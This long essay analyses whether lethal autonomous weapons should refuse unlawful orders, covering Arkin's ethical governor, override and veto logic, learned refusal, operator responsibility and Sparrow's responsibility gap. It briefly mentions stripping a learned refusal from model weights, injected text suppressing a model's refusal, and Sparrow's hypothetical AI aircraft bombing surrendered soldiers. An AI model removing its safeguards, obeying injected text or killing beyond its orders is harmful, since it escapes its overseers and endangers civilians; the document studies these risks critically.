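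In *Just say "no!" to lethal autonomous robotic weapons*, Fleischman (2015) draws on other researchers' argument that a formal system for moral reasoning would need a complete description of every relevant rule and fact, which nobody has in battle. He also cites a proof that a robot could face two options, one clearly better, and have no algorithm that can determine which. The proof is a smaller problem for a governor than for a machine that must always choose, because a governor can hold its fire when it can't reach an answer.

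Arkin answers the demand for completeness by narrowing the task. He told Robohub that his team never tried to capture all the laws of war, only those relevant to a specific operation, such as clearing a building or countering snipers. He would also restrict such weapons to high-intensity fighting between states and keep them out of counterinsurgency. These limits make the engineering more plausible, but they also exclude the wars in which fighters are hardest to tell from civilians, where a weapon that reliably refused would probably save the most lives.

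### An "ethical smoke-screen"

Fleischman would object to the governor even if it worked. He calls research on it immoral and an "ethical smoke-screen" that legitimises the development of autonomous weapons. In his view, a weapon that spares its owner's soldiers and seems to behave well makes it easier to decide to go to war. More battles could then lead to more deaths overall, even if fewer people died wrongly in each one. He wants engineers to refuse to take part, as the computer scientist David Parnas did when he withdrew from the American "Star Wars" missile defence programme in the 1980s.

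Arkin had set out his defence before Fleischman wrote. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he proposes that a machine should have to follow the law of war better than human soldiers do, but not perfectly. A machine that met this standard would save civilian lives, and militaries might even have a moral duty to use it.

There is room to improve on how human troops treat non-combatants. Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, cites a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on troops in Iraq. About 10 per cent of the soldiers and marines reported mistreating non-combatants, such as by hitting them or needlessly damaging their property. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect, and 17 per cent thought troops should treat all of them as insurgents.

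These figures support only part of Arkin's case, though. They cover abuse, as well as anger and contempt, which a machine doesn't feel. They don't cover mistaken identity, which is often the greater danger to civilians and which a governor with poor perception would do little to prevent. Arkin also had no comparable figures for the governor. He described his work as "baby-steps" and did not claim that a military could field it.

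The standard also doesn't answer Fleischman's worry that such weapons could lead to more wars. A weapon that halves civilian deaths per battle saves no civilians overall if it doubles the number of battles. Arkin acknowledges the concern, and in his survey for the Army, 69 per cent of respondents expected robots to make wars easier to start. That is only opinion, but Arkin's comparison with soldiers can't refute it because it covers only conduct within a war.

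Fleischman's smoke-screen charge is unconvincing as a claim about Arkin's motives, since Arkin supported a moratorium on deploying these weapons until they met international standards. It is more plausible as a prediction of how militaries will use the research. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that after handing in such a project, "you get little or no feedback", although the Defense Department kept talking to him. Fleischman will have been right about the research's effect if armed forces cite the possibility of ethical weapons while buying weapons without a governor.

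### Losing weapons after a bad strike

One part of Arkin's design, the ethical adaptor, does change with experience. After each strike, it compares the damage with what the governor predicted. If the damage is significantly worse, it adds points to a running total. Arkin and colleagues call this total "guilt", though they make clear that the robot feels nothing. As the total passes a series of limits, the robot loses its most destructive weapons first and eventually all of them, but it can still do reconnaissance.

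The robot's point total can't fall during a mission unless an operator overrides it. In one simulation, a robotic helicopter predicts that a guided bomb will kill no civilians and drops it, but ground forces then report two civilian deaths. The points for such an event equal *a* × (β − θ), where β measures how bad the outcome was, θ is a threshold set for each robot, and *a* is a factor between 0 and 1 that gets smaller as the mission gets more important. The same two deaths therefore restrict the robot less on a vital mission than on a routine one. A commander might want that, but it weakens the safeguard when the pressure to keep firing is greatest.

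The adaptor can only take weapons away from the robot, and it works only if someone finds out who died. Arkin excluded learning from the rest of the military design. He told Robohub he feared the robot would start to "generalize the targets in the field", though he accepted learning after a mission.

### Refusal learned from examples

A neural network would instead learn to refuse from examples. It is a large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a camera picture into an output such as "attack" or "hold". To train one for the drone, developers might simulate thousands of approaches and have officers and lawyers label each with the right answer. They could also draw examples from written doctrine. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) converts passages from the law of war, the rules of engagement and American military ethics regulations into multiple-choice questions, although it uses the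 questions to test language models rather than train them.

Suppose the network receives a picture of the launcher beside the playground, which the lawyers have labelled "hold", and gives holding a probability of only 0.2. A common measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, so the error here is about 1.6. The training program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. After many rounds with many pictures, the network might give holding a probability of 0.9, for an error of about 0.1, without anyone having given it a rule about schools.

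Developers train language models to decline requests in a broadly similar way. They usually start with sample answers, some of which are refusals. Then people or other models score the model's own answers, and further training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

The main advantage of this method is that it can cover cases nobody anticipated. *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Military Applications* (Hagos and Rawat, 2024) explains that a network can learn the essential features of its data and so generalise to new examples. If shelling had destroyed a school and the teachers now held classes under a tree, a written rule about school buildings would not apply. A weapon whose network had learned from many pictures of children sitting around an adult might still hold its fire. With suitable examples, it might even spare Orwell's half-dressed soldier, though no programmer had anticipated such a case.

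The same process can pick out the wrong feature. If most of the children in the training pictures wore bright clothes, the network might respond to the colours, and the weapon might attack schoolchildren in grey uniforms. Something similar may explain many of the refusals that FitzGerald's team recorded.

Such errors are hard to find because nobody can read the reason for a network's decision as they could read a written rule. The reason for a refusal is spread across a huge number of weights, and usually no single one of them stands for "school". Researchers can trace some of what happens inside a network, but not yet well enough to explain each decision reliably. A language model can write an explanation of its refusal, but the explanation is another output and may not describe what caused the refusal, so an operator who reads "children near the target" can't be sure that children were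 the cause.

Training a model to refuse more often doesn't necessarily make it more lawful. *WARBENCH* (2026) gave language models 136 military scenarios and concluded that their refusal rates were "completely decoupled" from how well they complied with the law of war. In most violations, the model failed to recognise that a legal constraint applied. Models rarely recognised a constraint and broke it anyway. The test used written questions, and developers have since released stronger models. But the governor has much the same problem, since its rule about schools applies only when the evidence includes a school.

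The two methods also differ in how easily someone can remove a refusal. An officer can disable a written rule by changing one setting, but the change is visible. Arkin's two-key permission would also stop one person from rewriting the rules that come from the law of war alone. Removing a learned refusal takes some technical work, as it did for FitzGerald's team, but an inspector looking at the altered weights would probably not notice anything missing. A military that relied on learned refusal would need to keep a secure record of the approved version and check each weapon's software against it.

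### Written rules with learned perception

Excluding learning from a weapon built in 2025 or 2026 would be difficult, because modern object-recognition software is usually a neural network. A manufacturer can freeze the network's weights before delivery, so that the weapon doesn't learn in the field and remains the version that the military tested. This meets only part of Arkin's concern, because even a frozen network generalises about targets whenever it classifies a vehicle that was not in its training data.

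A governor that relies on such a network has readable rules but gets its facts from a source that nobody can read, so its refusals are much easier to explain than its failures to refuse. If it refuses to attack because of a school, the operator can look at the picture and check whether there is one. If it attacks and kills twenty children, the log may show only that no prohibition applied. A lawyer could confirm that the rule about schools was active and that the software applied it correctly, but not find out why the network had classified the children as shadows.

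Researchers have been trying to combine networks with written rules, an approach called neuro-symbolic AI. The survey by Hagos and Rawat describes many military uses for it and gives a general formula, which in simplified form is *y* = *g*(*f*(*x*), *z*). In this formula, *f*(*x*) is the network's output for the input *x*, *z* is a written rule, and *g* is the method that combines them into the decision *y*. Hagos and Rawat note that *g* can take many forms, and the choice is crucial for a weapon. If *g* adds up scores, a very high confidence score for the target could outweigh a rule against firing near hospitals. To prevent this, *g* can let the rule block the attack regardless of the score, as Arkin's governor does.

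Civilian companies already sell a simple version. *SoK* (2025), a review of privacy techniques in AI, describes "guardrails", programmable rules that filter what passes between a language model and its users. It describes the rules in existing products, including Nvidia's NeMo, as loosely linked to the model, and warns that cleverly worded input may still get the model to misbehave.

*Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) points out that a system that is not a language model may contain one for a particular function. If the drone used a language model to interpret incoming messages, an enemy who could insert text into them might be able to trigger or suppress a refusal. A separate governor that took its evidence only from the sensors would be much harder to manipulate this way, though the enemy could still try to deceive the camera.

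Written rules also help in coalitions. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that an autonomous military system may have to operate alongside those of allied forces. Before an operation, two allies could compare their lists of prohibitions line by line and find, for instance, that only one forbids attacks near monuments. With trained networks, they could only test both on the same examples, which might not reveal the difference.

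A military could also use both a set of rules and a trained network, and have the drone fire only if neither blocks the attack. The rules would protect a hospital marked on the map, and the network might protect the class under the tree. If each caught 70 of every 100 bad orders, and their errors were independent, together they would catch 91. In practice they would catch fewer, because both would probably depend on the same camera, and neither could detect children hidden from it by an awning. A heat sensor or a second drone at a different angle might protect those children better than another rule would.

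## Who has the last word when operator and weapon disagree

Better sensors would make disagreements between a weapon and its operator rarer, but some would remain, and a designer has to decide in advance how to resolve them. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, proposed doing this with a responsibility advisor, a companion to the ethical governor. This software shows people what they are taking responsibility for when they send the weapon on a mission, and again if they override the governor. The researchers answer "an unequivocal yes" when they consider whether an armed robot has a right, or even a responsibility, to refuse an unethical order, but they also describe how people could override the refusal.

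### Accepting the mission

Before launch, the prototype takes the operator through five steps:

1. The operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of their latest training, and a server checks them.
2. The operator chooses a mission from a list that a commander has already screened.
3. The screen shows the mission's obligations, the rules that require the weapon to attack something, and the operator must accept them one at a time. With each comes a set of real cases from the news that raise the same ethical issues.
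4. The operator accepts, in the same way, any prohibitions that have changed since their training.
5. The operator types their name to take responsibility for the mission, and the advisor passes the rules to the governor.

Arkin and colleagues want the explanation of each obligation to cover how the weapon will recognise a combatant and judge proportionality. They would add expert ethicists' opinions on similar past missions.

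The operator of the drone over the walled yard might have to accept a rule such as "destroy rocket launchers inside the yard". Reading the rule slowly could expose bad wording, such as wording that also covers launchers already out of action, but it would not reveal the playground, which nobody at the control station knows about. The operator accepts a general rule some time before the drone meets the particular case. Ticking a box to continue also easily becomes a habit, as with software licences.

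The team's feasibility check could not detect that habit, because one of the experimenters played the naive user. This person prepared two missions. One was the funeral that the team also used to test the governor. The other was based on video of an Apache helicopter crew who shot three men planting a bomb and were then told to kill the one who was only wounded. The advisor displayed the right rules both times, so the software worked as intended, but the check did not test whether real operators would read the screens or change their minds. Arkin and colleagues wrote that experiments on users' decisions were under way, but Arkin's final report to the Army that September describes only a prototype and a demonstration.

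### Two kinds of override

During a mission the operator can override the governor, either to stop an attack it permits or to allow one it forbids. To stop an attack, one person at the console can press a control that Arkin described to Communications of the ACM as "like a big red button", without having to read anything first.

Overriding the weapon's refusal to fire is deliberately hard. The screen lists every prohibition the attack would break, with the reasons and, on request, the underlying law. The operator must tick off each one. Two people, ideally the operator and their immediate superior, must then send separate coded authorisations in the right order, and neither message may originate on the weapon. The advisor logs the override and immediately notifies legal counsel, both in the US military and at unnamed "International Authorities". The magazine's account mentions only military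 lawyers, an arrangement that governments seem more likely to accept.

The two-person rule adapts an older one. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007) recommended that no unmanned system fire without two independent messages, though one person could send both. Arkin and colleagues require two people, but only for overrides. The guide's 2021 successor, the *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition*, no longer lists the two-message rule among its precepts.

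A second person's authorisation protects well against one officer's malice or panic, but less well against a shared mistake. If the superior looks at the same picture and relies on the operator's description of it, the second authorisation adds little protection.

The case for this override comes from Michael Walzer, who allows that a soldier or statesman might have to break the laws of war in the face of an "imminent catastrophe". Arkin and colleagues want the weapon itself to follow the law whatever the consequences, and leave any exception to people. Once people use the override, the weapon counts as an extension of them and no longer as an autonomous robot. But the researchers do not generally recommend using the override, and add that "it may be wise to omit it entirely from the design", in which case the weapon could err only by not firing.

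That argument treats an override as a decision to break the law, but many overrides would not be. If the camera mistakes child-sized dummies for children, an operator who overrides the refusal is correcting an error, and the attack may be lawful. Leaving out the override stops operators from using it to commit crimes, but also from correcting false refusals. Whether leaving it out is wise depends largely on how often the governor is wrong, which a simulation with invented data can't show.

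A narrower override would preserve more of the governor's checks. The interface in the paper lets the operator remove one prohibition and keep the rest. If the operator lifted the rule about schools, the governor could still block an attack because of a hospital or because the expected damage was too high. It might be better still for the operator to mark the figures as dummies, which would correct the factual error and leave every rule in force. A dishonest operator could lie, but the log would then record the specific false statement and the operator's name.

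### One switch for two purposes

The paper also describes a blunter mechanism, a single override that reverses whatever the governor has decided. It combines the override and the governor's decision using exclusive-or, a logical operation that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

| Governor's setting | Operator's override | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | Off | Cannot fire | The refusal stands |
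| Do not fire | On | Can fire | The operator commands an attack despite the refusal |
| Permission to fire | Off | Can fire | The weapon carries out its obligation |
| Permission to fire | On | Cannot fire | The operator stops the attack |

Each row of the table makes sense by itself, but a fault arises if the governor's setting changes after the operator has pressed the switch. Arkin and colleagues do not discuss this case. The fault is an inference from their table, and nobody has reported it in a working weapon.

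At 10:14 the camera has detected no people near the launcher, so the governor permits the attack. The operator sees a ball fly over the wall, suspects that children are close by, and presses the override to stop the shot. Ten seconds later the camera detects the children, and the governor changes to "do not fire". But the override is still on, and it reverses the governor's decision. This moves the weapon from the last row of the table to the second, where it can fire even though the operator tried to stop the attack and the governor's rules forbid it.

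| Moment | Governor | Operator | Single override | Separate stop signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yard looks empty | Permits | Does nothing | Can fire | Can fire |
| Ball comes over the wall | Permits | Presses to stop | Cannot fire | Cannot fire |
| Camera detects children | Forbids | Leaves the switch on | **Can fire** | Cannot fire |

Such changes would be routine because the governor rechecks its rules on every cycle, as Arkin and colleagues explain. Even with permission, the weapon fires only if the control software proposes the attack, as it did for every enemy target it identified in the team's simulation.

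The same switch can also fail in the other direction, by blocking an attack that both the operator and the governor would allow. Suppose the operator overrides a refusal because the figures are dummies, and smoke then hides them from the camera. The governor now permits the attack, but the override reverses that decision too, so the drone does not fire. That is a nuisance in a planned strike, and possibly much worse for the helicopter crew counting on it.

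Separate signals for permitting and stopping an attack remove the fault, because a change in the governor's setting could then never turn a stop into permission. The first signal would permit an attack that the governor had blocked, and the second would stop any attack, whatever the governor's setting. The weapon could fire only if the governor or the first signal allowed it and nobody had sent the stop signal.

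The paper leaves some doubt about which mechanism was intended. Its table reverses the permission, but in a later passage the operator's emergency stop sets it to FALSE. Setting it to FALSE would avoid the double negative, but only if the value stays FALSE. If the governor overwrites that value on each cycle, the next cycle could restore permission and end the stop within a fraction of a second. A safe stop has to set permission to FALSE and hold it there until somebody deliberately releases it.

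### Whether the interface checks would catch the fault

The paper's safeguards for overriding a refusal to fire might catch the error before the drone fired. In the example, nobody has ticked off the rule about schools and no second person has authorised anything. If the software checked for both steps whenever the governor's output was "do not fire" and the override was on, it would block the shot because both were missing.

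The weapon might instead run those checks only when the operator presses the switch. The checks would then pass, because at that moment the governor was permitting the attack and the operator was stopping it, which needs no second person. Nobody pressed the switch when the weapon moved into the dangerous row, so the checks would not run then. The paper doesn't specify when the checks run, so two competent programmers could follow it and build weapons that behave differently.

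The interface could make matters worse. When the operator stops an attack, it is also supposed to show the obligations being set aside and let the operator remove them. Suppose the operator removes the obligation to destroy the launcher. The governor then has no obligation to attack, so it changes to "do not fire". If the override is still on, that change alone gives the weapon permission to fire, even if no children are nearby.

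For the checks to work, the software has to remember whether the operator pressed the switch to stop an attack or to permit one. That requires two signals, even if the console has one button, and it would be simpler and safer to build two separate signals from the start. In its 2007 guide, the Department of Defense told designers to prevent "hazardous system mode combinations or transitions", and it kept the phrase in the 2021 version. A weapon would break that precept if it gained permission to fire because its governor had just withdrawn permission.

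This error is in one table of a research prototype, and a proper safety review would probably find it. But it is easy to make, because "override" sounds like a single function when it covers two opposite ones.

### Three designs in symbols

With the signals separated, the choice between obedience and refusal comes down to three short formulas. Each letter stands for something that is either true or false:

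- *H*: a person has approved this attack.
- *G*: the weapon's own check permits it.
- *P*: people have used an override to permit it despite a refusal.
- *S*: a person has pressed stop.

| Design | The weapon fires if |
|---|---|
| Never refuses | *H* and not *S* |
| Veto | *H* and *G* and not *S* |
| Refusal with override | *H* and (*G* or *P*) and not *S* |

All three keep a human in the loop, because none fires unless *H* is true. The governor Arkin's team built has no *H* for each attack; the operator only accepts the obligations before the mission. Adding *H* to the governor produces Holland Michel's second option.

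The table shows how the drone over the yard behaves in five versions of the school case. The operator has approved the attack in all five, so *H* is always true. In the last two rows, *P* counts only for the design that has it.

| What happens | *G* | *P* | *S* | Never refuses | Veto | Refusal with override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The camera detects the children, and the operator doesn't notice | False | False | False | Fires | Holds | Holds |
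| Neither the camera nor the operator detects them | True | False | False | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| The camera misses them, but the operator sees them and presses stop | True | False | True | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| The "children" are dummies, and the operator insists on firing | False | True | False | Fires | Holds | Fires |
| The children are real, and the operator knows it and insists on firing | False | True | False | Fires | Holds | Fires |

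The weapon's ability to refuse protects the children from an inattentive operator only in the first row. In the second row, no design protects them, and in the third, the operator's ability to stop the weapon is enough.

The last two rows matter most for the choice between a veto and an override, because the four letters have the same values in both, although the operator is right in one and committing a crime in the other. No formula built from those letters can allow the first attack and block the second. The designer must therefore either let operators force through criminal attacks or accept false refusals that nobody can correct. Only a check outside the formula could tell the two cases apart, such as a superior looking at another camera's picture before adding an authorisation.

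### What a veto guarantees and what it costs

If the governor has a veto, the weapon fires only if a human consents and the governor has found no rule against the attack. The operator therefore cannot make it fire when the governor has found such a rule. An override lets the operator fire anyway. A veto thus provides control in the sense that the weapon never fires without human consent, but not in the sense that it always obeys the operator.

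Over holding fire, though, the person has the last word in every design. Nothing the governor decides can cancel *S*.

American safety guidance is fairly easy to reconcile with a veto. The Department of Defense's 2021 guide recommends that weapons fire only with human consent, or with the consent of an authorised controller under criteria that the operator has set or verified. That controller may be software. The guide makes consent a condition for firing, but does not require a weapon to fire whenever it has consent. It also describes a "deterministic checkpoint", where an operator or predictable software reviews what the system plans to do and may withhold approval. A governor with a veto would be roughly that kind of checkpoint.

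An opponent could cite another precept, that an unmanned system must not allow "subversion of an authorized human command or control". If two officers have authorised a strike and the drone still doesn't fire, that looks like subversion. A defender could reply that the armed forces chose and installed the rule, so the drone is following one authorised command over another. Both readings are possible, and the precepts are recommendations that a programme may depart from if it documents its reasons.

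Removing *H* changes the comparison more than any choice about refusal does. A veto becomes "*G* and not *S*", so a weapon that finds no rule against an attack will carry it out unless somebody intervenes. Miller (2025) argues in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* that weapons with a human on the loop may be morally acceptable under certain restrictive conditions, while those with a human out of the loop should be illegal. In these terms, the two differ in whether anyone is in a position to make *S* true, and a stop button on an unwatched console doesn't put anyone in that position.

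### Approvals that last too long

The formulas don't specify how long an approval lasts, and a careless choice could bring back some of the danger that separate signals removed. Suppose a drone with a veto refuses to fire at 10:14 because of the children. They go indoors at 10:18, and *G* becomes true. The operator's approval from 10:14 still stands, so the drone fires, though the operator may believe it won't. Nobody has checked whether the children might come back out. A refusal should therefore cancel the approval, and the operator should have to give a new one.

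An override can also become outdated. Suppose the operator uses it because the figures by the wall are dummies, and then a real child runs into the yard. *G* was already false and *P* is still true, so the governor has no way to signal a new objection. An override should therefore cover only the objection that the operator has answered, and it should expire within seconds. Having the operator correct the fact, by marking the figures as dummies, does this more naturally than switching off the refusal, because the governor can still treat the child as new evidence.

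If the enemy jams the radio link after the operator has approved the attack, neither *P* nor *S* can reach the drone. The weapon that never refuses is left with *H* alone, and it fires. The one with an override is left with *H* and *G*, so it works as a veto until contact returns. Where the enemy can jam the link, then, an override gives the operator less power than it seems to and the children more protection.

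A designer could have the drone treat a lost link as an order to stop. The Department of Defense's 2007 guide recommended something similar, that a system go into a predetermined state when it unexpectedly loses its command link. Drones of all three designs would then hold their fire, but any enemy with a jammer could stop the attack too.

### When a refusal is only a warning

Suppose the person who approved the attack can also override the weapon's refusal by pressing one more button. If the operator is willing to press it, *P* is true whenever it needs to be. The third formula then becomes "*H* and not *S*", the formula for a weapon that never refuses.

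Arkin and colleagues recommend nearly this arrangement for a weapon under an operator's direct control. If firing would break a rule, the first pull of the trigger displays a short warning, and only a second pull fires. They accurately call this a warning. A manufacturer could give the same mechanism a more appealing name, such as a right to refuse, but the weapon would work the same way.

A warning can still save lives if the weapon waits for the operator to press a second time and doesn't fire on a timer. The wording on the screen, "warning" or "attack refused", doesn't change this. Neither message does much to stop an operator who has learned to press twice without reading, and how often people would do this needs to be tested.

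A warning becomes a refusal when it takes effort to override. The second officer, the list of broken rules and the message to the lawyers all add effort, but they also take time. Suppose the whole procedure takes 90 seconds. If the target is a launcher that hasn't moved since morning, the delay matters little, and the operator can still make the drone fire. But if a ship's gun has ten seconds to hit an incoming missile, the crew couldn't finish the procedure in time, so the refusal would in practice be a veto.

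A designer who chooses "refusal with override" therefore also has to decide how long the override may take, given the time the fight allows. On the ship's gun, the override probably has to be a single press, which makes the refusal a warning, and the navy should train its crews to treat it as one. For the drone beside the school, the officers who set up the mission have to decide beforehand which mistake they would rather risk if the launcher is about to fire.

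## Whether refusal weakens the operator's responsibility

Suppose an operator knows that children are playing beside the walled yard and orders the strike anyway, and the drone refuses. The children are safe, but it would be odd to say that the operator has obeyed the law. In *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons*, the 2026 essay, Holland Michel argues that this should trouble anyone who expects refusal to make war more lawful. The argument goes roughly as follows:

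1. To comply with the law, a person must be able to follow it deliberately when they could have broken it.
2. A refusal stops a person from breaking the law, but it doesn't make that person follow it.
3. Someone whose unlawful order the weapon refuses has therefore neither complied nor violated. They have done "some third thing".
4. The more closely a weapon's refusals match the law, the less capacity its users have to comply for themselves.
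5. The accepted standards for using autonomous weapons lawfully require people to have that capacity.
6. So the better a weapon gets at refusing unlawful orders, the harder it becomes for its users to meet those standards.

Holland Michel accepts that the practical results might be indistinguishable from those of deliberate compliance, but objects that people would no longer be the ones following the law.

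The argument fits an operator who knows about the children much better than one who doesn't, because someone who gives a mistaken order usually wants to obey the law. In *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Devitt (2021) imagines that someone fires a projectile at a building and a child then walks inside. If the projectile could abort by itself, Devitt writes, preventing the harm "seems just". Devitt also compares a weapon that corrects its own course to an arrow with stabilisers, which still does what the archer intended even though nobody controls it in flight. A drone that breaks off an attack because of children the operator never noticed is arguably also doing what its operator intended.

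The remaining operators know the facts. Step 4, the step most open to doubt, covers all of them, including those whose orders the weapon never refuses.

### When a lawful order goes through

Suppose a careful operator studies a live picture, sees that the yard and the playground are empty, and orders the strike. The drone, which would have blocked an unlawful order, finds no rule against this one and fires.

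Philosophers have debated for decades the similar question of whether someone is morally responsible for an act only if they could have done otherwise. Many people believe this principle, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) notes that everyday excuses such as "I had no choice" seem to rest on it. Frankfurt's *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) argues that the principle is false.

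In Frankfurt's example, a man called Black wants Jones to do something. Black can tell what Jones is about to decide, and if Jones is going to decide against it, Black will step in with a threat, a potion or direct interference with Jones's brain. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems just as responsible as he would have been without Black. Frankfurt adds in a footnote that a machine programmed to do the same could take Black's place.

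Applying Frankfurt's case to weapons is an inference, since he was not writing about them, but it fits the careful operator well. The operator is freer than Jones, because Black would have changed Jones's decision, while the drone could only have blocked the attack after the operator had decided to kill the children and given the order.

Philosophers still dispute Frankfurt's conclusion. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* describes a common reply, that Jones keeps a "flicker of freedom" because he could at least have shown the early sign of a different decision that would have set off Black's device. It is hard to say whether such a slight alternative can support responsibility. But the operator has a more substantial alternative, a complete unlawful order, and so seems responsible whether or not Frankfurt is right.

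Frankfurt's reply depends on why the operator acted. He ends by proposing that people are not responsible for an act if they did it *only because* they could not have done otherwise. Suppose an officer would rather destroy the school, and orders a strike on the launcher only because the drone would refuse to attack the school. That officer still obeys the law but earns little credit for it, like a driver who slows down only for speed cameras.

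Suppose an operator doesn't look at the picture, trusting the drone to catch any problem, and the yard happens to be empty. The strike harms no civilians, but the operator has neglected the duty to verify the target. Holland Michel writes that refusal short-circuits the "natural loop of compliance" between a person's intention and the law, which fairly describes this case.

The two operators differ in what philosophers call guidance control, the basis of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account of meaningful human control. In Devitt's summary, people have guidance control over an action if they can reason it through, can weigh the ethical considerations and change course because of them, and make the decision by their own reasoning. The careful operator did all of this, while the trusting operator could have but didn't. Both used the same drone, so its power to refuse can't by itself weaken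 people's compliance.

Part of Holland Michel's worry still holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes responsibility for an action from responsibility for its consequences. The careful operator can take credit for ordering a lawful strike, but perhaps not for the absence of an unlawful one, since the drone would have prevented it anyway.

### When the weapon blocks a crime

The operator who knowingly orders an attack on the children is in a different position. Holland Michel asks readers at least to name the "third thing", and for this operator criminal law has long had a name: attempt. If a soldier aims at a prisoner and pulls the trigger but the rifle jams, the soldier has still attempted murder. The Rome Statute covers attempts in which a person takes a substantial step towards a war crime and the crime fails because of circumstances independent of that person's intentions.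 A drone's refusal seems to be such a circumstance.

If that is right, the blocked operator still has agency, despite having lost power. The operator formed an intention, chose a target and gave an order, and a court could judge all three. Convicting someone of an attempt would make little sense if they had no agency.

The reply is weaker in practice than in principle. A prosecutor would have to prove intent, and the weapon's known ability to refuse gives the accused a new defence, that they never expected the drone to fire. Recklessness is a bigger problem, because the law of attempt generally requires intent. An operator who orders a strike without caring whether anyone is in the playground may not have intended to kill civilians, and may face military discipline at most if the drone refuses. The refusal saves the children, but it also means there are no deaths to prompt an investigation.

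Good records would help. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a "legal interlock" that blocks any attack outside the mission plan, along with a record of who authorised each attack and under which instrument. A military could use this record to review refused orders as well as completed strikes. But Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, warns that tracing a decision does not by itself hold anyone to account for it. Someone has to be willing to use the log as evidence, and a government that ordered a crime probably won't be.

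After a veto, an operator's change of heart makes no difference to what happens. If the operator can override the refusal, however, they have to choose again, now knowing what the drone detected. Withdrawing the order is then a deliberate choice to follow the law, which Holland Michel fears will disappear. An operator who insists on the order can no longer plead ignorance. The objection is therefore strongest against a veto and much weaker against a refusal that people can override.

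Slavkovik and colleagues reach a related view about machines in general. They regard machines as tools that extend a person's will, and conclude that a person should be able to make a machine break a norm, provided the person understands that it will do so and accepts liability. They would let users override refusals based on law or ethics, but not where obeying would endanger people nearby, such as workers around an industrial robot, because those people can't consent to the risk.

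A weapon is hard to place in this scheme. Firing next to a school is both unlawful and dangerous to bystanders who haven't consented, and the operator could override a refusal based on the law but not one based on the danger to bystanders. The second basis seems closer to Slavkovik and colleagues' reasons. But almost every attack endangers somebody who hasn't consented, so a military would need a narrower rule, perhaps one that covers only civilians.

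### Relying on the weapon to catch mistakes

Operators may also give riskier orders because they expect the weapon to catch their mistakes, which is a practical counterpart to Holland Michel's argument. Trusting the weapon in this way might then become normal among operators.

Suppose a weapon refuses a share *c* of bad orders, and bad orders become *k* times as common once operators rely on its refusals. For every bad order that got through before, *k* × (1 − *c*) now get through. Refusal therefore reduces wrongful strikes only if *k* is less than 1 / (1 − *c*).

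| Share of bad orders the weapon refuses | Increase in bad orders that would cancel the benefit |
|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 70% | 3.3 times |
| 90% | 10 times |

Suppose operators of a weapon that never refuses give 10 bad orders in every 1,000. A weapon that catches 70 per cent of them lets 3 through. If its operators become careless and give 40 bad orders, it lets 12 through, and civilians are worse off than with the weapon that never refuses. A mediocre check is the most dangerous, because even a modest loss of care cancels its benefit. The table may also understate the harm, since operators who stop looking will miss people the drone can't detect either, such as children under an awning.

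Road safety offers some evidence that people behave this way. In a study of Munich taxis in the 1980s, the psychologists Aschenbrenner and Biehl compared cabs with and without anti-lock brakes. Both groups had accidents at about the same rate, and observers who rode along without telling the drivers they were being watched found that drivers with anti-lock brakes drove less carefully. These drivers seem to have used the extra safety to drive faster and turn more sharply.

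The comparison with taxi drivers only partly applies to operators. A taxi driver feels the brakes work every day and earns more by driving faster, whereas an operator may go months without a refusal. But an operator at a control station risks other people's lives rather than their own, which is a reason to expect less caution. The students in Skitka's experiment, who missed more events when they had a computer aid to detect them, were in a situation closer to the operator's, though they had nothing at stake. We can't estimate *k* for an armed drone from either study.

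Filler raises a more gradual version of the worry, drawing on the philosopher Shannon Vallor's view that people keep the skill of moral judgement only by practising it. If checklists and prompts replace that judgement, people may lose the skill. Filler presents this as a risk, not a measured effect, and it applies to any system that takes over part of the decision. But it gives Holland Michel's fourth step some support that the Frankfurt case can't remove, because an army that used such drones for ten years might have fewer careful operators, even if a drone's ability to refuse makes no single careful operator less responsible.

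A military could reduce the risk by treating each correct refusal as a near miss, as airlines do when two aircraft come too close, and asking why the operator gave the order. Operators would then have a reason to keep checking.

### The responsibility gap

In the cases discussed so far, a person has given each order. Autonomous weapons also raise the older problem of who is to blame when a weapon does something nobody ordered or expected. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias called this the "responsibility gap". If a machine learns as it operates, its makers and users may be unable to predict what it will do, and it seems unfair to blame them for what they couldn't predict or control.

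In *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow (2007) applies the idea to war. He imagines an aircraft run by sophisticated artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would commit a war crime, and Sparrow considers who could be held responsible when the aircraft does it.

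The programmers could be held responsible if they had been negligent. But they may have warned the buyer that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets, and a system that learns from experience can make choices they neither intended nor foresaw. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their grown children do.

Militaries prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible. An officer who orders artillery fire accepts the risk that shells will land in the wrong place, and is responsible if they do. Sparrow thinks this works for existing weapons but becomes unfair once the machine really chooses its own targets, because the officer would then take the blame for decisions made by someone or something else.

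The machine itself can't be held responsible for the attack, because responsibility requires the possibility of punishment, and punishment requires the ability to suffer. A robot that could truly suffer would have moral claims of its own, so sending it to war in place of a human soldier would still put someone who matters morally at risk of death.

Sparrow likens such weapons to child soldiers, who act on their own decisions but are too young to bear the blame for them. He holds that a just war requires someone to be answerable for each death, so he concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

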